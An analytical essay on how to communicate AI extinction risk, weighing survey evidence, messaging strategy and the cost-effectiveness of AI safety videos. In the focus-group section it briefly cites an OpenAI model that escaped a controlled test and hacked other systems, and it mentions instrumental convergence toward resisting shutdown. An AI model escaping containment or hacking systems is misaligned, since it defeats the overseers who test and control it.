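That last reason explains much of the disagreement. Someone who fears losing a job may ask for retraining or unemployment benefits, and a worried parent may ask for age limits, but neither has a reason to demand a worldwide halt. A message can therefore be more popular than others and still fail to build support for the policy its sponsors want. Also, MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their advisers, who may react differently from a sample of the public.

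However, the evidence that blunt speech works is weak. Nate Soares's essay for MIRI, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, relies mostly on anecdotes and endorsements of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares recalls that he and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a good result for such a blunt book, but most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Soares acknowledges that the evidence is partly filtered. Nobody sent a milder version of the book to a similar group, so the endorsements can't show that bluntness helped.

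Soares also describes a disagreement about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. Someone who helped draft it thought a slightly weaker bill might have succeeded. Soares thought the bill should have been much more explicit about extinction, because politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry. He admits that the veto fits both views, so we can't use it to decide which is right.

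Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that both camps in this dispute say what they honestly believe and also think their own message is better public relations. People who favour gradual reform think a moderate tone keeps them on good terms with governments and companies, while MIRI thinks the public is sick of consultant-tested messages. It would be surprising if the honest message were always the most effective one, so each camp has reason to be suspicious of its own conclusion.

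The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). The ranking is evidence of reach, but not of changed beliefs, and MIRI wrote that it was early to assess the book's impact confidently.

MIRI says it is telling the truth as it knows it, but a candid speaker can still be wrong. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would mislead people by repeating the title of MIRI's book. To be candid, that person would say 5% and add that this is far too high a risk.

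Outreach may be able to cover both everyday harms and extinction. Engagious, a consultancy, ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, using dials to record their reactions to messages. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present concerns such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the OpenAI model that escaped a controlled test and hacked others, and only then turning to future catastrophe. Engagious reports that this sequence worked with men and women of both ideologies.

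The sequence makes sense if people find extinction hard to picture, because the escape gives them a real event to start from. But favourable reactions in a focus group don't show that anyone changed their mind. To find out whether the order matters, an experimenter would have to give other people the same three parts in a different order.

### Comparisons that provoke disagreement

Comparing AI to a more familiar danger can show how serious the risk is, but it also gives people something else to disagree with. Rethink Priorities collected explanations from 342 people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and many objected to its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad".

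Some of these people may still support action on AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that readers could take the sentence to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it belongs to the same broad class of dangers, or only that governments should include it among the risks they work on. Someone who rejects the first reading could still accept the last.

Climate change came up often, although the sentence doesn't mention it. Respondents below the median age were more likely than older ones to say other priorities mattered more (43% against 28%). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be confirmed in another sample. Commenters on the study disagreed about whether the sentence should have included climate change. Leaving it out may look dismissive to people on the left, while adding it may put off people on the right. One commenter noted that nobody seems to know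 how large either effect is.

Respondents who said AI was not yet a threat often seemed to assume that nobody needed to prepare. Rethink Priorities suggests explaining why preparations must start early, which advocates can do without predicting that dangerous systems will arrive soon. Another 8.8% of responses mentioned that people would control AI, often because people program it. Explaining why programming AI may not be enough to control it would address these respondents better than another comparison with nuclear war.

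Only 2.9% of survey responses, or about ten people, dismissed the risk as science fiction. Advocates who soften their message to avoid that reaction may be worrying about the wrong objection. But the survey dates from 2023, and people's written reasons aren't always their real ones. Someone who dislikes the idea of AI risk may write down the first objection that comes to mind.

The messenger could also matter. One commenter suspected that "nerdy white men" do most of the talking about AI risk and that other people conclude it isn't their concern. David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied that, in the organisation's surveys, women had been more supportive than men of a pause and of regulation. That is some evidence against the suspicion, but women might have been even more supportive if they had heard from other speakers. Moss noted that an experiment on this would be fairly simple. Researchers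 could give everyone the same text and vary only the author's name and description.

### What machine learning researchers like to read

Machine learning researchers don't seem to like the introductions that people already worried about AI would choose for them. In a 2022 pilot survey, 28 researchers with papers at leading conferences rated introductory texts and talks from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were.

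The researchers liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, the most. Their next choices were a talk by Vael Gates about the interviews with 97 AI researchers and an article by Samuel Bowman, another machine learning researcher. They liked essays by Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith least, although both are popular in the effective altruism community. The researchers wanted to hear from people in their own field and asked for empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk.

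Researchers can like a text without being persuaded by it. As readers of the results pointed out, Steinhardt's series barely mentions AI alignment and never explicitly claims that AI could cause extinction, and an excellent article on another subject might have scored even higher. Carlsmith argued directly for a conclusion that many researchers reject, so we would expect a low score for agreement even if he changed some minds. The survey would have been more informative if it had also measured, before and after each item, how likely the researchers thought a catastrophe was.

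An uncontroversial introduction could still be a useful first step. A researcher who enjoys Steinhardt's posts may start thinking about how future systems could behave unexpectedly, and be more receptive to arguments about extinction a year later. Or the researcher may carry on as before. A survey that ends with the ratings can't show which happened.

The preference for machine learning researchers could also be a preference for status. People may find the same argument deeper and less speculative when a respected colleague makes it than when a stranger does. One reader proposed swapping the authors' names to separate the effect of trust in the source from the effect of the text's quality. Gates's talk did well although Gates is not an AI researcher, so status probably isn't the whole explanation. But Gates also helped run the survey, so some participants may have favored the talk out of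 politeness.

### Do sceptical experts know the arguments?

If experts are sceptical because they haven't heard the arguments for AI risk, explaining those arguments should achieve more than finding a better tone. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he emailed. He asked how well they knew several AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off.

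Among the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Experts who knew such terms were somewhat less likely to think that people exaggerate catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23 for instrumental convergence. They were also less likely to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

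Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. That is possible, but about ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are usually worried because of their work. Ten such people can produce a modest correlation in a sample of 111 even if familiarity has no effect on anyone else. As with Gates's interviews, the causation could also run the other way. Not knowing a term is also weak evidence of not knowing the argument, since 51% of the experts agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Nor is unfamiliarity with specialised terms limited to AI safety, since 41% of the respondents were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a concept from machine learning.

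Field also tested whether reading changed their views by randomly assigning each expert one of four excerpts. One was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Bill Joy's excerpt warned mainly about other technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's described a dramatic near future. The control text was a Wired article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the texts had similar effects. Readers rated Russell's excerpt most favourably.

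Field suggests that experts may hold worldviews that are hard to change, but the experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided. A comparison between two groups of 22 has an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect only if the effect is at least 0.84. Even the mock newspaper article about AI's everyday harms had a smaller effect than that, so Field could easily have missed a useful difference between the Russell and Aschenbrenner texts.

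### Ideas that get simplified on the way

A message that starts out accurate can be wrong by the time it reaches most of its audience. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible, described this problem in 2017 in its "fidelity model" of spreading ideas, where fidelity means how accurately an idea is passed on.

In the model, fidelity depends on four features of the way an idea spreads: how many related ideas it leaves room for, how much detail it allows, whether people are in a setting where they can think the idea over, and whether the speaker can adapt to feedback. A long private conversation does well on all four, while a news segment does badly on most, because the producer chooses what to cut and the speaker can't correct a viewer who misunderstands.

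The argument for AI risk has several parts that are easily lost in retelling. An advocate may say that a very capable system could resist being switched off because it can't achieve its goal while off. A journalist may shorten this to "AI will want to survive", and a reader may tell a friend that the machines will become conscious and hate us. If each retelling has an 80% chance of preserving an important detail, that detail will survive three retellings only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

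Some people in Rethink Priorities' survey did reject a version like the friend's, writing that AI has no emotions and therefore no reason to take over. But they may have got that version from films rather than from badly simplified outreach. None of the AI risk studies above follows an argument from one person to the next, so they don't test the fidelity model. Researchers could test it by having one person read an essay and explain it to a second, who explains it to a third, and then checking which parts of the argument remain.

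### Weak arguments and later resistance

Bad arguments could do lasting harm if people learn to reject good ones along with them. This worry is based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. He thought that hearing a weak argument against a belief, together with a refutation, could protect the belief against stronger ones later, much as a vaccine containing a weakened virus helps the body fight off a stronger one.

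He tested this on beliefs that people had rarely heard anyone question, such as that it is good to brush your teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments against the belief along with refutations, and others read only arguments in its favour. Those who had read the refutations held on to their belief better when a stronger attack followed. They even resisted arguments the refutations had not covered, perhaps because they had realised the belief needed defending.

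The theory implies that someone who thinks AI is safe might hear a careless claim that chatbots are plotting against us, read a convincing refutation, and later dismiss a much better argument for AI risk. If so, the careless claim would have a negative effect that appears only when the person hears the better argument, and an experiment that ended before then would miss it.

But McGuire's participants started with a firm belief, and many people have no settled view of extinction from AI. They may also fail to notice that an argument is weak, like the people in AI Impacts' poll who found the dummy argument about music production compelling. A weak argument that nobody refutes might do little harm, or even persuade a few people.

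None of the AI risk experiments described above gave people a weak argument with a refutation, then a strong argument later. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a related experiment in which participants talked with a language model that tried to change their views. Some first saw a general warning, which helped protect them against persuasion. But they were warned about a persuader rather than shown a refuted argument, and the aim was to protect people from AI persuasion, not to test messages about AI risk.

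A direct test would need three groups. One would read a weak argument for AI risk and its refutation, another would read the weak argument alone, and the third would read about something else. A week later, everyone would read the same strong argument. If the theory applies, the group that read the refutation should change its beliefs least.

Advocates could use inoculation themselves, by raising common objections and answering them before their opponents do. Kestin and Soares did something like this at Harvard, where Soares answered counterarguments on stage. If inoculation works here, people who heard his answers should keep their new beliefs longer when they meet the objections elsewhere. No later survey tested this.

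## Should a fixed budget buy more reach or better material?

An organisation with a fixed budget can try to reach new people, reach the same people again, or improve its message. The main public comparison of AI risk videos can't show which option is best, because it multiplies minutes watched by personal judgements that can reverse the ranking. Evidence from climate messages suggests that reaching new people is the better use of money, unless it costs about twice as much per person as reaching someone a second time. Improving the message is worthwhile mainly for campaigns with a large audience.

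Advocates are already spending on reach. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were signing up content creators to warn people about AI. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* offers twenty people three months of paid work, and justifies the cost by estimating that each dollar spent on such videos yields about 120 viewer minutes, each being one minute of video watched by one person.

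### Counting minutes and weighting them

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), ranked about ten channels and podcasts with this formula:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

Chen and Abramovitch divided the total by the cost of the videos. Chen works at Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects. They wrote in its newsletter that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might fund more of them.

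The first three factors are viewing figures. Abramovitch wrote a program that collected each video's views and length from YouTube, and assumed that people watched 33% of a video on average. When creators sent their own data, he used that instead.

Audience quality is 1 for a random person anywhere in the world and higher for people with more influence or more useful skills. Most values should lie between 1 and 10, but an audience of only the US president might get a billion. Fidelity here means how well a minute of video conveys an important message, compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If a funder values four minutes of a video as much as one minute of Miles's, that video's fidelity is 1/4. Alignment of message runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to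 hear. A funder who mainly wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and values calls for a pause half as much, would score a video about a pause at 0.5.

Abramovitch and Chen count unpaid work as a cost, valued at the salary the creator could have earned elsewhere, and subtract income from advertising and sponsors. They estimate that Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, cost $750,000 and earned $500,000, so they divide its minutes by $250,000, which triples its score. If its revenue rose to $700,000, its score would rise another fivefold with the same minutes. A show that covered all its costs would have an infinite score, even though it would need a donor's money least.

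By this measure, good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar. AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their content, ranked near the top, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and very short videos generally did worse. Rational Animations, which makes expensive animated films, ranked eighth despite having the most views, and the interview show Doom Debates was third from the bottom.

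Abramovitch and Chen estimate that YouTube advertising and a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement each buy about 8 viewer minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global income to watch would buy 10. These figures exclude the cost of making the video. They are also unweighted, so they should be compared with Mox's unweighted 120 minutes per dollar, which is at least twelve times as many.

### Two invented videos

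Suppose video A gets 1,000,000 views, lasts 20 minutes and costs $50,000, and people watch 30% of it on average. That is 6 million viewer minutes, or 120 per dollar. Video B gets 50,000 views, lasts 60 minutes and costs $20,000, and people watch 40% of it. That is 1.2 million viewer minutes, or 60 per dollar.

Before any weighting, A, a broad and slightly confused video, gets 120 minutes per dollar, twice as many as B, a careful video for engineers. Suppose a funder multiplies the three quality factors together and gets 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. A then gets 24 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar and B gets 48. B is the better use of money whenever its combined weight is more than twice A's.

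Real disagreements about the weights are much larger than that. Michaël Trazzi, who runs the YouTube channel The Inside View and posts clips about AI on TikTok, objected to the ranking in the comments on the comparison. Abramovitch had given Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2 and his TikTok clips 0.1. Trazzi's estimates were 2.7 and 1.0, which are 13.5 and 10 times as high.

Trazzi also said the TikTok viewing figures were too low by a factor of ten. He eventually counted 4.15 million minutes, or about 160 per dollar at the $26,000 cost that Abramovitch insisted on. Abramovitch's quality weight reduces this to 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, among the worst results, while Trazzi's leaves it at 160, which puts the clips among the good channels. Trazzi has an obvious interest in the result, but a disinterested evaluator would also have to choose a weight.

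Miles's rank also depends on the weights. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that his videos had received about 32 million viewer minutes for $1 million, or only 32 minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a quality weight of 12, which raises the result to about 380 if the other two weights are 1. Abramovitch had asked around 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and says all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos.

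That is evidence of influence that view counts could not have provided. But Abramovitch found most of these people at two San Francisco gathering places popular with people interested in AI safety. Asking there is a good way to find out who persuaded people to join the field. However, it misses everyone who watched Miles and did nothing, and everyone a newer channel will persuade five years from now.

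Even the unweighted figures are uncertain. Miles replied that viewers had spent 46 million minutes on his channel and that his grants came to about $300,000. That would be 155 minutes per dollar, nearly five times the original estimate, though it leaves out the value of his unpaid time. Abramovitch and Chen presented their numbers as early work and invited people to enter their own weights. Abramovitch wrote that the numbers should not cause large shifts in funding. He and Chen also pointed out that they had measured average results, whereas a donor needs to know what the next dollar would achieve.

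### Is the hundredth minute worth as much as the first?

The formula counts one person watching for an hour the same as sixty people watching for a minute each. Michael Dickens objected that the hundredth minute probably matters far less to a viewer than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, followed by 80,000 Hours' channel AI in Context with 36.

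Abramovitch replied that the value of extra minutes falls only slightly, and asked when anyone had ever acted because of a video shorter than a minute. He would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than a hundred million watch for two minutes. That preference implies that an hour is worth about 18 times as much as two minutes, although it is 30 times as long. This roughly fits a rule in which the value of a viewing is proportional to its length in minutes raised to the power 0.85.

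Experiments on persuasion suggest a much steeper fall. In the British studies of political conversations with AI, nine times as many minutes, or more than five times as many words, changed opinions only about 40% to 50% more. Both results fit an effect that grows with length raised to a power of about 0.2. The table applies different powers to the invented videos and includes the weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Views average 6 minutes for A and 24 for B. Scores are comparable only within a row.

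| How value grows with minutes watched | Score of A | Score of B | Better buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion, as in the formula | 24 | 48 | B |
| Power of 0.85, from Abramovitch's trade-off | 18 | 30 | B |
| Power of 0.5 (the square root) | 9.8 | 9.8 | Equal |
| Power of 0.2, from political persuasion | 5.7 | 3.8 | A |

So a funder who wants to shift the average opinion of many people should probably prefer A, even with weights that strongly favour B. A funder who hopes that a few viewers will change careers has more reason to trust Abramovitch's figure, because it is hard to imagine anyone doing that after watching for a minute. Advertisers also seem to think longer videos have more influence. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, commented that long videos earn roughly 10 to 100 times more per view than short ones. But advertisers want sales, and people can buy a product without changing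 their mind about anything important.

### Minutes, beliefs and emails

Viewer minutes measure exposure, and nothing in the formula measures whether viewers understood or believed the video. One commenter compared this to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Researchers have measured how many cases each net prevents, but nobody has measured how much a minute of AI risk video changes beliefs.

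The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory wrote that his organisation's media work had yielded 254 minutes of viewing or reading per dollar and had persuaded around 1.8 million people that AI is an existential risk. The second figure assumes that 22% of the audience changed their minds and stayed persuaded. But the organisation's surveys took their second measurement immediately after people read the article or watched the video, so they don't show whether the change lasted. The audience estimates rest mostly on newspaper circulation, which includes many people who buy a newspaper without reading the opinion page, and he admitted they may be too high.

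Other critics would count the actions that videos prompt. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, cites a video by Siliconversations, a fairly small YouTube channel, that asked viewers to email their political representatives. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI, the campaign group behind the emailing tool, had 1.4 million views but apparently produced far fewer emails. Trazzi thinks the Siliconversations video worked because it was entirely about sending the email.

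Trazzi therefore suggests multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks, as well as by the quality weights. A video that asks for nothing would then score zero, even if it changed a million minds. The formula would also give higher scores to channels whose viewers were already convinced, since they are the easiest to get an email from. Trazzi acknowledges that his formula may be short-sighted, because a video can be the first step towards a career change that takes years.

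Abramovitch, whom Trazzi quotes, agrees that funders really want to buy engagement, career changes, protests or letters to the government. He treats minutes as a stand-in for these and plans to give books and articles more weight, because reading takes more effort than watching. But the effort of reading isn't evidence that a text persuades, and the AI persuasion experiments with real petitions found no evidence that effects on behaviour were correlated with effects on attitudes.

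### What AI in Context cost

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, reviewed the first two long videos on its channel AI in Context in December 2025. One tells the story of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes more capable than people. The other is about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
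| Total cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Reported cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Viewer minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |

The last row follows from the costs and hours above it. The cost of the first video depends on how much an hour of staff time is worth. Abramovitch and Chen had put the video's cost at $126,000, with almost the same direct spending.

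These excellent results surprised 80,000 Hours, which had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. At 50,000 views, with the same nine and a half minutes per view, the video would have produced about 3 viewer minutes per dollar, fewer than YouTube advertising. Anyone who now funds a similar video could get either outcome. A ranking like Abramovitch and Chen's also consists mostly of channels that survived, so it probably overstates how well the average attempt does.

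80,000 Hours estimates that an hour of video is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. Video viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and probably engage less deeply, but they are also less likely to have found the organisation without the video. On that estimate, the first video cost between $0.33 and $33 for the equivalent of one website hour. Even $33 is towards the low end of what 80,000 Hours pays in other programmes it considers worthwhile.

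So the estimated value of an hour varies by a factor of 100, while the two videos' costs per hour differ by a factor of less than four. More precise cost figures would barely reduce the uncertainty. The organisation says it lacks good data on who watches and whether their behaviour changes, and a team member called this the biggest open question for the channel.

### A plan to test the weights

According to Manifund, an economics student at Berkeley proposed a $14,800 project to help funders use YouTube's engagement figures to estimate how well viewers understand videos. The student would hold eight watch parties of ten people each, and observe how well they understood the videos and whether they wanted to learn more. Three trained raters would score transcripts and comments from about 50 videos, and four experts would check the scoring rules. The student would then look for links between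 understanding and the engagement figures.

No results seem to have appeared. The plan has no control group and focuses on comprehension and curiosity, so it can't show whether a video changed anyone's estimate of the risk. People in Berkeley who accept $40 an hour to watch videos about AI safety are also very different from people who come across one on their phones.

A randomised experiment could replace several of the weights. Researchers would show video A, video B or an unrelated control video to random groups drawn from the intended audience, let them stop watching whenever they liked, and ask about their beliefs a month later. The difference between each group and the control group would reflect the video's length, the share watched and its persuasiveness. The funder would still have to decide whose beliefs matter most, because that depends on its goals.

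### Where to spend the next dollar

A funder can compare reaching new people, repeating a message to the same people, and improving the message by how much each changes beliefs and for how long. One point-week is a rise of one percentage point in one person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, lasting one week. Suppose a message raises a person's estimate by five points, and four weeks later the organisation has money for one more exposure. It could show the message to someone new or to the same person again, or it could instead pay for a message that is 20% more effective. A second showing to the same person might only bring the effect back up to five points, or it might add another five.

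The table shows the gain per person over the following 48 weeks under two patterns of fading, both similar to results from political experiments.

| Use of the money | Effect halves every week | Effect halves in the first week, then stays |
|---|---|---|
| A new person | 7.2 | 121 |
| The same person, effect returns to 5 points | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| The same person, another 5 points added | 7.2 | 121 |
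| A message 20% more effective, per future viewer | 1.4 | 24 |

If effects fade completely, little remains after four weeks, so reminding someone does almost as much as reaching a new person. If part of the effect is permanent and reminders only restore the rest, a new person is worth about a hundred times as much as a reminder. Reminders do as well as new people in both columns only if the effects of repeated exposures add up, and the evidence on repetition gives little reason to expect that. Reminders would do better still if people needed several exposures to understand an argument. Trazzi, in *Why I'm posting AI safety related clips on TikTok*, describes learning about *AI 2027* from an interview, then the text itself, then two videos, and understanding more each time. But he works on the subject, and most people who half-understand an interview don't go on to read the report.

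In the study of climate messages, three messages to one person had about twice the effect of one message over eight weeks. As a rough estimate, sending one message to each of three people would have had about 50% more effect in total than sending all three to one person.

Reminders are a better use of the budget if reaching a new person costs more than about twice as much as reaching a previous viewer, which can easily happen. The *AI 2027* video brought AI in Context about 197,000 subscribers, whom YouTube may show the next video at no extra cost, and 80,000 Hours can email a newsletter to 500,000 people. New people also tend to get more expensive to reach as a campaign grows, because the most interested ones come first. However, subscribers are the people who liked the first video most, so they may have the least left to learn from the second.

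A funder often can't tell whether they are buying new viewers or more exposures for the same ones. Trazzi suspects that people who watch AI safety videos on YouTube tend to subscribe to all the channels, so a new channel's views may mostly come from people who already watch the others. He argues that original material should therefore get extra credit, since these viewers would learn little from a sixth video about *AI 2027*. Before paying for reach, a funder could ask a sample of a channel's viewers whether they had seen anything on the subject before.

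Unlike both kinds of exposure, a better message is paid for once and improves every later viewing. Making a message 20% more effective does as much good as reaching 20% more viewers, if the extra viewers would respond like the others. A campaign spending $500,000 on reach should therefore be willing to pay up to $100,000 for that improvement, while one spending $10,000 should pay at most $2,000.

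On YouTube, improving a video can also increase its reach. In a comment on his own post, Trazzi claims that a video that is 10% better gets far more than 10% extra promotion from YouTube. If he is right, funders don't have to choose entirely between reach and quality. But YouTube can only measure quality by what people click on and keep watching, so a video can improve by that measure while its argument gets less accurate.

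A 20% improvement in a message's effect on beliefs is also hard to detect. If the old message has a standardised effect of 0.10 and the new one 0.12, an experiment would need about 39,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $2 per participant, that would cost about $157,000, which only makes sense for a campaign that spends at least $785,000 on reach. Detecting a message that works twice as well would take only about 1,600 people per version. Smaller campaigns should therefore test very different messages against each other instead of refining one.
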